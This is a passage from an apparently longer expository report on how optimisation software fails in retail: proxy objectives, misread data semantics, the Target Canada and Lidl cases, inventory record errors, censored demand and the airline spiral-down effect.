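4. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and it rises with each of those.
5. The optimiser keeps going until the proxy is as high as the resource limit and the floors allow.

If the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy therefore ends up at its floor. If a missing feature were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the optimiser could not have finished.

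A shop might have 100 staff hours a week to divide between filling shelves (x hours) and checking for spoiled food (y hours). If the value to the owner is 2√x + √y, each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before. The best division is 80 hours of filling and 20 hours of checking, worth 22.4. If the software instead maximises a proxy, the fullness of the shelves, it assigns all 100 hours to filling them. Nobody checks the food, and the value falls to 20.

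That loss is modest. The main theorem concerns unlimited losses, and it needs a further condition. For any level of value, however low, the set of states that are within the cost limit and worth at least that much to the owner must be compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and is bounded in every direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, then for any such proxy and any level of value, optimisation will leave the owner at or below that level, provided the floor of a missing feature is low enough. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a form of diminishing returns is enough to satisfy the condition. The features must contribute separately to value and to cost, the value gained per unit of resource must fall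 towards zero as a feature grows, and the resource cost of an extra unit must never drop below some positive minimum.

The in-stock rate fits the proof well, because each extra unit on the shelf raises it slightly and adds to the expected leftovers. Revenue fits less well. Cutting the price below 10 would lower revenue as well as raise costs, so the software stops at 10 instead of pushing costs to an extreme. That price still loses 200, so a proxy can do serious harm even when it doesn't meet the theorem's premises.

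Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. It is too weak in one respect, because the theorem covers only what would happen if the floors were low enough. In the shop, the hours spent checking food cannot fall below zero, and this floor limits the damage. If the shop starts with 10 hours on shelves and 90 on checking, handing everything to the shelf-filling software raises the value from 15.8 to 20.

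Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes any owner for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than zero, the set of states worth at least zero contains every possible state. That set is unbounded in the model, so it is not compact. But a bad proxy can still hurt an owner whose losses are limited.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is best for the owner, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its floor. The state that is best for the proxy has all the missing features at their floors, so it cannot be best for the owner when the condition holds. The shop meets this condition because the best division includes 20 hours of checking.

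Actual Balance holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its floor now, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave the owner worse off than doing nothing. A shop that starts with 50 hours on each task meets the condition, because its present value is 21.2 and no division of hours that leaves out checking is worth more than 20. The shop that starts with 10 and 90 does not, so the same proxy can help a badly run shop and harm a well-run one.

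These results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. Neth treats this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for slow changes in public policy. A shop can take less reassurance from it, because a solver can go straight to the best-scoring order on its first night. The premise that features always compete is more doubtful. A shop that wastes staff time may be able to get both fuller shelves and fresher food, so optimising either measure might do no harm for a while.

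### Proxies that are good enough

Nobody can write down everything an owner cares about, so anyone who objects to all proxies would have to object to all optimisation software. Measuring the full goal also costs money. Neth says that if finding and optimising the full goal costs c, it is worth doing only when c is no more than the value lost by optimising the proxy (the regret of the proxy's decision). In the newsvendor shop, aiming to fill 95% of demand loses less than 2 a day, so a market study to replace that target with the exact cost of a missed sale would have to be very cheap to pay for itself.

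Hitch defended sub-optimisation on similar grounds. Analysts have to cut problems down to a workable size, and he thought they could still reach useful conclusions without first solving the whole organisation's problem, as long as they chose criteria consistent with higher-level aims.

A proxy can be good enough only under the conditions in which it was chosen. Suppose the supplier raises the unit cost from 4 to 8 while the selling price stays at 10. A missed sale now costs the shop 2 and a leftover costs it 7, so the best order falls to 77, with an expected profit of about 120. The software keeps ordering 118 to fill 95% of demand, and expected profit drops to about 27. Meeting the target now costs the shop 92 a day, up from less than 2, but the service report looks the same. People can also raise a proxy without improving anything, as staff at Target Canada did with the in-stock figure.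 Sometimes the proxy was never close to the goal. Laufer and colleagues cite health software that used the predicted cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser to change anything that the proxy omits. In the shop that starts with 50 hours on each task, a rule that protects the 50 hours of checking would prevent the loss, but it would also block the move to the best division, 80 and 20. The other is to revise the proxy as conditions change, so that it always covers the features that currently matter most. They prove that this improves the outcome if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the revisions. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state, provided each revised proxy covers the features where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good and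 the least good.

Neth replies that this assumes the original problem is already solved. To know which features currently matter most, the owner would have to measure all of them and their effect on the overall goal, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. In the two-task shop, the revised proxy would include both tasks, which makes it the full objective.

Neth prefers a more modest approach, which is to optimise the best available proxy, monitor whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to determine. Some effects are slow, such as the loss of customers who give up on a shop after finding its shelves empty. Others have several possible causes. If profit falls in the month after a shop raises its in-stock target, the cause may be the new target or a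 competitor that has opened nearby.

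## Errors in what the data mean

A shop with the right objective and a sound model of demand can still order the wrong amount if its software misreads a number. If the field "width" holds the value 12, the field alone doesn't show whether that is in centimetres or inches, or whether it includes the packaging. Data semantics covers what a recorded value refers to, its unit, the time it applies to and the definition used. A program that treats 12 inches as 12 centimetres makes a semantic error, even though the measurement was correct.

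Madnick, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, argued in *Improving Data Quality Through Effective Use of Data Semantics* that many apparent data quality problems are really misinterpretations. He compared the price-to-earnings ratio of the car maker Daimler-Benz on four financial information services within a few minutes. The figures were 5.57, 7.46, 11.6 and 19.19, and all four were correct. Every service divided the share price by earnings, but one counted only the last quarter's earnings, while others counted a full year's. A full year could mean the calendar year, the fiscal year, the last four quarters, or three past quarters and an estimate of the current one. A trader who saw 19.19 on one service and 5.57 on another the next day might rush to buy shares, although nothing about the company had changed.

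One way to tell a misread value from a wrong one is to ask what would repair it. If a program reads box dimensions in inches as centimetres, multiplying them all by 2.54 repairs them. No such rule helps when somebody types 21 instead of 12, and somebody has to measure the box again. The test is harder to apply when half the staff type inches and the other half centimetres. Every entry is then correct in the unit its author used, but 12 looks the same in either unit, so nobody can convert the field without knowing who typed what. Axelrod, in *Quality Data Through Enterprise Information Architecture*, argues that firms cannot solve semantic problems by working with the data alone.

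### The usual ambiguities

| What is ambiguous | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | A carton weighs 50 pounds. A program that reads 50 kilograms sends its trucks out less than half full. |
| Pack size | A shop orders 10, meaning ten shirts. The supplier sends ten cases of 24. |
| Currency | A quote of 3.10 in US dollars looks cheaper than one of 3.90 in Canadian dollars, but costs 4.19 at an exchange rate of 1.35. |
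| Tax | A price of 10 that includes 20% sales tax brings the shop only 8.33. |
| Order of dimensions | A box 10 cm wide and 40 cm tall, read as 40 wide and 10 tall, appears to fit under a shelf 35 cm high. |
| Date | Goods "due 1 June" leave the supplier on 1 June and arrive on 11 June. |
| Stock | A shop has 60 units on hand, but customers have already reserved 40 of them. |
| Placeholder | A clerk who doesn't know the purchase cost types 0.01 so that the form will save. |
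| Valuation | Stock worth 40,000 is 10,000 units at a purchase price of 4, or 4,000 units at a retail price of 10. |

The harm from misreading a figure depends on the decision that uses it. The newsvendor shop buys at 4, sells at 10 and clears leftovers at 1, and with these figures its best order is 113 units. Suppose the price of 10 includes tax, so the shop keeps only 8.33. The best order is then 107, but ordering 113 reduces profit by less than 2 a day. The error matters more when the software chooses which product to stock, because it calculates a profit of 502 a day when the shop earns only 346. If another product in the same space would earn 400, the software will keep the wrong one.

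The mistake about reserved stock costs more. The software counts 60 units as available and orders 53 to bring the total to 113. Customers have reserved 40, so only 73 are left for other customers, and the shop loses about 91 in expected profit that day.

The placeholder cost of 0.01 is the most dangerous. With a clearance price of 1, every unit appears to earn at least 0.99 even if nobody buys it at full price, so the software will order as many units as its constraints allow. A budget of 500 does not prevent this, because the budget check uses the same false cost and permits 50,000 units, which would really cost 200,000. An optimiser that compares all the products will tend to pick this one, which a person choosing a few products to stock might never look at.

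It can also be unclear what a code or name refers to. A SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is the code a shop uses to track a product. Talisman points out in *Before the Structure* that it may refer to one particular item, a class of items the shop treats alike, or something intangible such as a warranty. Company names can be ambiguous too. Madnick imagines MIT asking how much it bought from IBM this year and IBM asking how much it sold to MIT. The answers may differ because MIT also buys IBM computers from shops. They also depend on whether "MIT" includes Lincoln Laboratory, whose budget is about as large as the rest of the institute's.

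Some records are right for one purpose and wrong for another. Suppose a customer buys four flavours of yoghurt at the same price, and the cashier scans the strawberry one four times. Lokad, which sells supply chain software, notes that such scanning errors leave the amount charged and the number of items correct. The record is therefore reliable for accounting, but a program that uses it to reorder by flavour will send too much strawberry. Lokad warns that deleting every suspicious record would usually do more harm than good, since the customer did buy four yoghurts.

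### Target Canada

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and filed for creditor protection there in January 2015. Castaldo based *The Last Days of Target* on interviews with close to 30 former employees, who spoke anonymously. The article appeared in the magazine Canadian Business on the first anniversary of the filing. Target declined to comment on specific issues.

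Adapting the systems Target used in the United States would have taken too long, so it bought software from the German company SAP to store its product data. The SAP software passed the data to a program that forecast demand and replenished stock, and to another that ran the warehouses, so one bad entry could cause errors in several programs.

Target blamed other retailers' problems with SAP on mistakes in converting old data. It had no old Canadian data to convert, so its staff had to enter about 75,000 products by hand, with dozens of fields for each. Young merchandising assistants with a few weeks' training and a tight deadline collected most of the details from suppliers. A former employee told Castaldo that nobody had told the assistants the data had to be right. The system could not yet warn them of mistakes.

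Problems appeared in 2012, when Target began ordering for the launch. A team investigated and found dimensions in inches instead of centimetres, dimensions in the wrong order, wrong currencies, missing information and a great many typing errors. Only some of these were semantic errors. A typing error is a wrong value, and a better understanding of what the field meant would not have corrected it.

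The team estimated that information in the system was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98 to 99% in the United States. The 30% figure is ambiguous. If it was the share of individual fields that were right, the data were close to useless. If it was the share of products without a single error, and each product had 50 fields that went wrong independently, 97.6% of the fields could have been right. That would still have been bad for a system that needs many correct fields to move one product.

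### From the record to the shelf

Overseas goods did not fit into shipping containers as planned, which can happen when a program reads measurements in the wrong unit. A box measuring 20 by 15 by 10 inches takes up about 0.049 cubic metres. A program that reads the same figures as centimetres calculates 0.003 cubic metres. It would plan for 10,000 boxes in 30 cubic metres of space, where only about 610 fit. Each dimension is wrong by a factor of 2.54, so the volume is wrong by a factor of 16.4.

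The stores' replenishment software also used the dimensions of each product and shelf to work out when employees should bring out more stock. Suppose a product 6 inches wide stands in a single row on a shelf 90 cm wide. Five fit, but if the software records the width as 6 cm, it calculates that fifteen fit. It will then treat a full shelf as two-thirds empty and request ten more units that won't fit. The software was so unreliable in the first three stores that Tony Fisher, the president of Target Canada, turned it off. Employees had to walk the floor and check each shelf until Target turned the software on again later that year.

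Errors in the recorded number of items per box held up goods in the warehouses. Castaldo gives the example of an order for 1,000 toothbrushes. Someone at head office enters it as ten boxes of 100, but it arrives as four boxes of 250. Although the total is right, the warehouse software has no record of such a shipment and cannot process it, so workers put it in a "problem area". When a store runs out of toothbrushes, the replenishment program can order more, but the warehouse cannot release the ones it has. This happens at any warehouse, but it happened alarmingly often at Target Canada.

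SCDigest's *Wrong Units of Measure on Cases Played Key Role in Disastrous Launch* (2014) relays a Reuters report in which two former warehouse employees described boxes that held 12 shirts when the system expected 24. Goods were entering the warehouses faster than they were leaving. If a warehouse misses an error like this and sends a store ten such boxes, the store receives 120 shirts but its records show 240. When the shirts run out, the replenishment program does not reorder, because its figures show 120 still in stock.

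Some workers changed the goods to match the record. If a crate was supposed to hold a dozen boxes of paper towels but held ten, they might cut it open, add two and tape it shut. Another company, totes Isotoner, had used a slower but sounder solution at a new warehouse that SCDigest's editor worked on in 1998. The same case label there could mean 12, 24 or 36 items, so workers in an inspection area checked the contents of the cases and relabelled any that were wrong.

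A misread date may have delayed deliveries as well. Target used "in-DC date" to mean the day goods should reach its distribution centre. According to one former employee, some of the larger suppliers thought it meant the day they should ship the goods. Suppose the journey takes ten days, the stores sell 100 units a day, and Target keeps three days' spare stock. The first such delivery arrives ten days late, so the shelves are empty for seven days and Target loses 700 sales, though the supplier records it as on time. Target Canada discovered the misunderstanding only in 2014. Other former employees dispute this account and say the mix-up had a limited effect.

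### The switch that hid empty shelves

Head office often saw items listed as in stock while angry store staff phoned to ask where they were. In 2014, a small group of employees found part of the explanation. The replenishment system had a function that prompted the distribution centres to send more of a product when a store ran out, and some of the business analysts responsible for it were deliberately turning it off.

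Target judged these analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a vice-president could call them about a low figure. When an analyst switched off automatic requests for more stock of a product, the system did not report that product as out of stock. Suppose an analyst looks after 200 products and 60 have run out, so the score is 70%. If the analyst switches off requests for 50 of those 60 and the report leaves them out, the score rises to 140 out of 150, or 93%. The stores are still out of all 60 products, and the system no longer automatically requests more stock for 50 of them.

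This was a bad proxy, and it also corrupted the data. Head office assumed that a product with no out-of-stock report was on the shelf, but for some products somebody had stopped the reports. Two people involved in the discovery told Castaldo that human error may have played a part, because the software was new and the company did not fully understand it.

Mark Schindele, who had replaced Fisher, ordered the function fully activated, and the company saw for the first time how low its in-stock rates were. A team then built a tool that reported when anybody turned the function off and whether there was a good reason, such as a seasonal product, and analysts could no longer turn it off for some products.

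### The clean-up

Target had tried to repair its product data before the stores opened. In autumn 2012 it stopped the merchandising division's normal work for a "data week", in which staff had to confirm every value with suppliers. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, or 75,000 to 120,000 values. At ten seconds a value, checking even the smaller number would take one person 208 hours. Staff also had to remove dummy values left over from the SAP setup.

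The corrections took two weeks instead of one. Employees in Canada could not load them themselves and had to send them to a Target office in India. One former employee said contractors there sometimes mixed up correct data, while another said they mostly did a good job. The exercise removed the worst errors, but individual departments needed further rounds of checking into the following year.

An automatic check on new entries came only in 2014. If a product's barcode number was one digit short, for instance, the system blocked the purchase order until somebody corrected the number. Target's American systems already had such checks. They work well for impossible values, but a format check would accept a wrong case pack of ten boxes of 100, because that is a possible case pack, and a shipping date entered in place of an arrival date, because it is still a valid date.

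Target (2014) also reported that it physically counted the inventory at all its Canadian stores and then reset its systems. A count can correct the recorded number of shirts in a store, but it will not correct the label that lists a box of 12 as a box of 24.

### What the data did not cause

Target Canada would have ordered too much even with correct product data, because its forecasting program needed years of sales history to be useful and the new stores had none. Buyers relied instead on optimistic projections from the American headquarters, which treated the Canadian locations like established American stores. Some suppliers said Target would sell twice as much as Zellers, the discount chain whose leases it had taken over, and buyers used that estimate in the first forecasts.

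These numbers were bad predictions, not misread data, and a bad prediction can cost more than a misread field. If the newsvendor shop expects average demand of 200 instead of 100, with the same spread, it will order 213 units and earn 261 a day instead of 502. The regret is 241, compared with 91 for mistaking reserved stock for available stock. At Target Canada the two kinds of error also made each other worse, because the excess goods all arrived at the same time at warehouses that data errors were already slowing down.

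The hurried launch caused much of this. Target had paid $1.8 billion for the Zellers leases and did not want to pay rent on closed stores, so it planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013. The schedule left little time to train staff, check data entry, or fix problems before the next stores opened. The losses cannot be divided between the haste and the data errors, because the haste produced many of the errors. The checkouts had separate faults, such as giving the wrong change, which look like ordinary programming bugs.

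In its court filing, *Factum of the Applicants* (2015), Target Canada projected losses of more than C$2.5 billion before tax by the end of January 2015, over three times what it had originally expected. It blamed problems of scale, supply chain difficulties, pricing and product mix, and the lack of a Canadian online shop. Fortune (2015) listed location first, because most of the Zellers stores were run-down and badly laid out for Target. Accenture, Target's consultancy on the SAP project, said an independent review had found no connection between its work and the problems Castaldo describes.

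By late 2014 the data were better and the shelves fuller, but Brian Cornell, Target's new chief executive, found few customers when he toured Canadian stores around that time. Shoppers may have seen too many empty shelves to come back, in which case the data errors were still costing Target money after it had corrected them. Or they may have disliked the prices and locations and would have stayed away regardless. Castaldo's interviews and the court filing are not enough to determine which mattered more.

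### Lidl's stock values

In 2018 the German discount supermarket chain Lidl abandoned a new SAP inventory system that it had been planning since 2011. *Lidl cancels SAP introduction having sunk €500 million into it* (2018), from the trade site Consultancy.uk, reports that Lidl valued its stock at purchase prices, whereas the standard SAP software for retailers used retail prices. Lidl did not want to change its method, so engineers adapted the software. The software's performance then fell and its costs rose.

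Suppose a shop holds 10,000 units that it bought at 4 and sells at 10. The stock is worth 40,000 at purchase value and 100,000 at retail value. If the shop cuts the price to 8, the retail value falls to 80,000 and the purchase value stays the same. A program that expects purchase values would record the fall of 20,000 as 5,000 units leaving the shop, although nobody has bought anything. Neither basis is wrong, and Madnick and Zhu, in *Addressing the Challenges of Aggregational and Temporal Ontological Heterogeneity*, describe the issue in such cases as how to use data from one context in another.

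The evidence that this difference made the project fail is weaker than the story's fame suggests. RetailDetail and Consultancy.uk give the same account, but they are not independent, because both draw on the German newspaper Handelsblatt. Neither Lidl nor SAP had confirmed the €500 million figure when Consultancy.uk reported it. Lidl's chief executive, Jesper Hoyer, told staff only that the company could not reach its original goals at an acceptable cost.

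There are other explanations for the cancellation. MRPeasy's *Lidl cancels SAP ERP implementation after spending 500M Euro and seven years* translates a German report that the system did not suit countries with high turnover and had gone into use only in Austria, Northern Ireland and the United States. Lokad, which discloses that it competes with SAP, blamed the design of SAP's technology. Both explanations are compatible with the dispute over stock values, because heavy adaptation can make software slow. If the Handelsblatt account is right, Lidl noticed the difference in meaning and did not misread its data, but found the difference very expensive to remove.

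### Semantic drift

A field's meaning can also change while its name and format stay the same, which is called semantic drift. Vermorel gives the example of a "confirmed_order" field, which may record something quite different from the day before after a software update or a workaround invented by users. Suppose the field used to count only the orders that suppliers had accepted and now counts every order the shop has sent. If the shop needs 600 units next week, has 100 on hand and sees 500 "confirmed", it will order nothing. If suppliers then refuse 200 of those 500, the shop will be 200 short.

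In *Semantic drift and semantic integrity*, published by the technology firm Thoughtworks, the firm's consultant Raul Vega describes how such changes happen. Changing the structure of a database is expensive, so a team may reuse an existing field. A status column meant for shipping updates may then also hold payment failures and fraud alerts. Data also lose their context as they move between departments. A billing team may include tax and discounts in a "transaction", while a marketing analyst means only the value of the goods. In time the people who knew the original rules leave, and new developers have to guess them from the field names. Vega expects AI-written code to speed this up, because it can apply a misunderstanding across a whole company at once and still look clean to a reviewer. He gives no measurements to support this.

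Drift is a particular problem for forecasts, which compare old records with new ones. Suppose the newsvendor shop's sales figures included 20% tax until March and exclude it from April. Monthly takings appear to fall from 12,000 to 10,000, although customers are buying just as much. A program that scales its whole forecast down by a sixth will order 94 units instead of 113 and lose the shop about 21 a day in expected profit. Madnick describes the same problem with IBM's number of employees. Anyone comparing today's figure with an old one has to decide whether to count the staff of Lotus, a software company that IBM bought in between, in both years.

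Vermorel claims that drift is a greater hazard than numerical inaccuracy. He writes that the errors practitioners worry about, such as a bad count or a late barcode scan, are "minor and usually contained". He has a commercial interest in clients accepting this view, because he founded Lokad, which sells software that computes supply chain decisions from their data. In an interview for Lokad (2019), he had already argued that "bad data" was not the main problem in such projects, and that companies should document their data and clarify what the data mean.

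A good argument still supports his claim. Suppose a chain has 1,000 products with 100 units of each on record, and every count is off by 5 units in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is typically off by about 160 units out of 100,000. Now suppose the counts are perfect, but the software mistakes stock on hand for available stock when customers have reserved a fifth of every product. The total is then off by 20,000, all in the same direction. Misreadings are also more likely than miscounts to involve large factors, such as a dozen units to a case, which do the most damage to an order. Lokad (2025) adds that most firms' records of what they bought, sold and shipped must be good enough, or the firms would not survive. It says the real problems are in settings that people maintain by hand and in confusion over what fields mean.

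But the errors cancel out only in the chain's total. Replenishment software decides for one product in one shop at a time, and a record of 5 units for an empty shelf can stop it reordering that product. Vermorel supports his comparison with reasoning and an example, but doesn't measure how often either kind of error occurs or what it costs. Target Canada only partly supports him. Confusion over units and dates fits his emphasis on meaning, but many of the errors were typing mistakes or missing data, and most had been there from the start rather than appearing gradually. The analysts' use of the replenishment switch comes closest to what he describes, because it changed what a missing stock alert meant.

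Software can resolve some differences in meaning automatically. Madnick's group at MIT developed Context Interchange, which stores descriptions of what the values in each source mean and what each user expects. If a database gives lengths in feet and the user wants metres, the system detects the conflict and converts the figures. This works only if someone has described both the source and the user's expectations correctly, and a description becomes wrong when the meaning of a field changes.

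Writing those descriptions is slow. Lokad reports that its data preparation projects typically start with less than one line of documentation per field and end with about a page for each. A product record like Target Canada's, with 50 to 80 fields, would therefore need roughly 50 to 80 pages, and somebody would have to revise them after every update or workaround that changed what a field recorded.

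## Inventory errors that feed on themselves

Some errors last because the software's own decisions produce data that seem to confirm them. If a record shows stock that isn't there, the software may not reorder the item, so customers can't buy it and the record never changes. Software that treats sales as demand may also order too little, causing the low sales that it forecasts next.

### Stock that exists only in the records

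Shops rarely count their stock. The software usually estimates the current stock by adding each delivery to the last figure and subtracting each sale. If somebody steals or breaks a unit and nobody reports it, the record stays the same. Any difference between the recorded and the actual stock is called an inventory record inaccuracy.

Suppose a shop reorders a product when its recorded stock falls to 5. The record shows 6, but thieves have taken all 6. Customers cannot buy the product, so no sale brings the record down to 5, and it will show 6 until somebody checks the shelf. Researchers call this inventory freezing.

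In *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (2004), Kang and Gershwin simulated a shop selling one product for a year. Demand averaged 10 units a day, and deliveries took three days. The software ordered 50 units whenever the recorded stock, plus any units already on order, fell to 41. Of those 41 units, 30 covered expected sales until the delivery and 11 were a safety margin. With accurate records, the shop missed 0.5% of its potential sales.

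Kang and Gershwin then made some units disappear without changing the record. When one unit vanished for every hundred that customers wanted, the shop missed 17% of its sales. Over a year, fewer than 40 vanished units caused about 620 missed sales. At a loss rate of 2.4%, the shop missed more than half.

At a loss of 0.1 units a day, the safety margin lasts about 110 days. After that, the shelf starts to run empty before each delivery. Nothing sells while the shelf is empty, so the recorded stock stops falling, but every delivery still adds 50 to it. The lowest level the record reaches between deliveries therefore gradually rises. Once that level is above 41, the software stops ordering.

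Faster deliveries made the problem worse because they allow a smaller safety margin and leave less time for the recorded stock to keep falling while an order is on its way. With instant delivery, a loss rate of 1% stopped ordering after 95 days on average, and the shop missed about three quarters of its sales over the year.

A loss rate of 1% is realistic. Kang and Gershwin cite a European survey in which unexplained losses came to about 1% of retail sales. They also describe a trial in which the records for one best-selling product overstated its stock by 5% of sales after eight weeks. The simulation's assumption that no employee notices the empty shelf before the annual count is less realistic.

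### How many records are wrong

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in inaccuracy, compared with 2.7% for differences between stores. In the average store of the global retailer that Kang and Gershwin studied, 51% of records were exactly right and 76% were within five units.

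The 65% figure includes records that are wrong by a single unit. If a shop sells hundreds of cans of beans, an error of five may not matter, as Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025) point out in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*. They found 37 academic papers that measured record errors, and counted 47 uses of a measure across them. More than half of those uses only sorted records into right and wrong, sometimes with a margin of tolerance, and only nine could show whether a record was too high or too low. Right-or-wrong measures were also the most common among the 25 retail executives they interviewed.

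The direction of an inventory error matters because a record that is too high can stop orders, while one that is too low leads the software to order early and fill the back room. Two chains could both report that 65% of their records are wrong, even though one has surplus stock and the other has empty shelves.

Freezing is harder to measure. ECR Retail Loss, a retail industry group, reports a series of twelve stock counts of wine and spirits, toys and pet care at one retailer. About 8.8% of the products had no physical stock throughout. The group treats these as frozen, though the retailer may have stopped selling some of them.

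### What happened when shops corrected their records

ECR Retail Loss also commissioned a trial with seven European retailers. The retailers and researchers matched pairs of stores by location, size and other characteristics. After an initial count in both stores, the researchers tracked sales for twelve weeks. Staff then counted the stock again and corrected the records in one store of each pair, and the researchers tracked sales in both stores for another twelve weeks. They filtered out the effects of promotions and analysed about 233,000 products that met their conditions.

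At all seven retailers, the corrected stores sold more than their partners, by 3.8% to 8.4%. The gain was over 14% for products with large record errors and about 2% for those with small ones, as one would expect if the corrections caused it. However, the calculation compared sales only after the count, so the gain would include any earlier difference between the stores. The researchers note that they were not trying to establish causation.

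Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, used a stronger method, difference-in-differences, at a British supermarket chain. They studied 5,657 products sold in two city-centre convenience stores, only one of which did a full inventory count. They then compared the change in that store, from the two months before the count to the two months after, with the change in the other store.

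| | Average sales per product before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store with corrected records | £3.96 | £3.67 | −£0.29 |
| Control store | £4.21 | £3.53 | −£0.69 |

Sales fell in both stores, but by £0.40 less in the store with corrected records, a difference equal to 11% of the control store's later sales. The 11% is not comparable with the earlier 4 to 8% because the calculations differ. The earlier formula gives a gain of only about 4% for these two stores, because it ignores that the corrected store was selling 6% less to begin with.

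An obvious weakness is the use of only one pair of stores, because a competitor opening near the control store during those months could have produced the same result. Rekik and colleagues found no significant difference in the stores' earlier trends, but two months is a short time to detect one. The gain was also 65% larger in the second month than in the first, although they had expected it to fade.

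The gain came entirely from products whose records had been too high. Products with accurate records showed no gain, which is evidence against a general boost from tidier shelves or from events outside the store. But the analysis doesn't adjust for how well each group of products sold before the count. Fast-selling products tend to have larger record errors, so part of the apparent gain may be a difference in sales that existed before the count. There is some evidence against this, because products whose records were too low showed no gain, even though their errors were linked to fast sales in much the same way.

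The seven-retailer trial contradicts this, since it found gains for products whether their stock records were too high or too low. Its explanation is that employees who see a stock of zero on their handheld device don't search the back room, where the missing units are.

Both studies may also have missed some of the benefit because they included only products that sold both before and after the count. This excludes any product that was frozen for the whole of the earlier period. Rekik and colleagues had no figures for the cost of a count, so their result does not show whether counting increased profit.

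### Getting a frozen product moving again

A larger safety margin is an expensive solution. In Kang and Gershwin's simulation, the shop had to raise its reorder point from 41 to 73 to bring missed sales back to 0.5% when the loss rate was 1%, and to 145 when it was 3%. Counting the stock twice a year worked much better, but it takes labour and may mean closing the store.

Another method is to subtract the average loss from the record every day. This prevents permanent freezing because the record keeps falling even when nothing sells. But the method needs a good estimate of the loss. If the estimate is too low, the shelves run empty, and if it is two percentage points too high, the average stock more than doubles.

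The software can also treat a lack of sales as evidence that the shelf is empty. If a product usually sells ten units a day, one day without a sale almost certainly means that it has run out, so the software can set the stock record to zero and order more. The same inference would often be wrong for a product that sells slowly. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Retailers' dirty little secret* describes a more careful method by researcher Adam Mersereau, which replaces the single stock figure with a probability for each possible stock level.

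Suppose a product sells one unit a day on average, with sales arriving at random, and the software gives a 5% chance that the shelf is empty. A stocked shelf would go three days without a sale about 5% of the time, while an empty one always would. After three such days, the chance that the shelf is empty is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 51%.

It may then be worth sending somebody to check the stock. Radio tags could replace such guesses with direct measurements, but the shop would have to pay for tags and readers, and the readings might contain errors.

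### Sales read as demand

A program can fall into a similar loop even if every stock record is right. Suppose the newsvendor shop has a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, as before. Its program uses average sales under the current order as its demand forecast and orders that amount next period. The first order is 100.

| Order | Expected sales | Expected customers turned away | Expected leftovers | Expected daily profit |
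|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 12.0 | 492 |
| 88 | 81 | 19 | 6.9 | 466 |
| 81 | 76 | 24 | 4.8 | 443 |
| 76 | 73 | 27 | 3.7 | 425 |

The shop sells out on busy days, and its sales data don't include the customers it turns away. On quiet days it sells less than it ordered. Average sales are therefore always below the order, and the next order falls by the average number of leftovers. By the tenth round the order is about 62, while average demand is still 100.

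An analyst who compared the forecasts with sales would think the program was improving. The forecast exceeds sales by 12 units in the first round and by less than 4 in the fourth, because by then the shop sells out on most days, and on those days sales equal the order.

The shop's demand data are censored because it records only sales, which stop when the stock runs out. A better ordering rule does not solve this. Suppose the program starts at the right order, 113, but in each period fits a bell curve to recorded sales and applies the newsvendor rule to it. Its orders fall to 103, 97 and then 94. A program that directly orders the two-thirds quantile of its recorded sales can get stuck instead. If it starts at 80, it sells all 80 on three days out of four, so the quantile is 80 and the order never rises.

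### The spiral-down effect in airline seats

Airlines face a version of the newsvendor problem when they sell the same seats at two fares. Low-fare customers usually book first, so the airline reserves some seats, called the protection level, for later customers who will pay more. If the fares are 1 and 0.7, the airline loses 0.3 when it sells a seat at the low fare that it could have sold at the high fare, and 0.7 when it reserves a seat that stays empty. The best protection level is therefore the 30th percentile of high-fare demand, because 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3. This is Littlewood's rule, and it assumes that high-fare demand does not depend on how many low-fare tickets are on sale.

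*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies what happens when an airline's assumptions about its customers are wrong. Suppose some customers would pay the high fare but buy a cheap ticket if one is available. When the airline offers more cheap tickets, these customers buy them, and high-fare sales fall. The forecasting program then lowers its estimate of high-fare demand, so on the next flight the airline protects fewer seats for high-fare customers and offers even more cheap tickets. As this repeats, protection levels, high-fare sales and revenue can all spiral down.

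Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier short paper with the same title, give an example of a plane with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who will buy only at the low fare arrive first, followed by 50 who will buy at either fare but prefer the low one, and then 50 who will buy only at the high fare. The airline's model leaves out the flexible customers and assumes 75 low-fare customers followed by 75 high-fare ones. Using this model, the airline calculates that it should protect 70 seats for the high fare, but the best number is 95.

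If the airline kept to 70, the error would cost it little, since revenue would average about 91 a flight, compared with 96 at the best level. Instead, the airline starts by protecting all 100 seats and adjusts the number after each flight according to its high-fare sales. In ten simulated runs, the protection level fell to zero, the worst possible value, where revenue is about 71 a flight. Fitting the wrong model to more data made the decisions worse, whereas in the earlier example of a shop with a fixed standard deviation, more data merely failed to help.

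The problem would remain even if the airline recorded every high-fare request, including those from customers who arrive after the plane is full, because the count would still depend on how many flexible customers had already bought a cheap ticket. Kleywegt and colleagues point out that "demand for high-fare tickets" has no definite value until you specify what else is on offer. Littlewood's rule is correct and the spiral does not occur when there are no flexible customers, all low-fare customers book first, and the airline can observe all high-fare demand.

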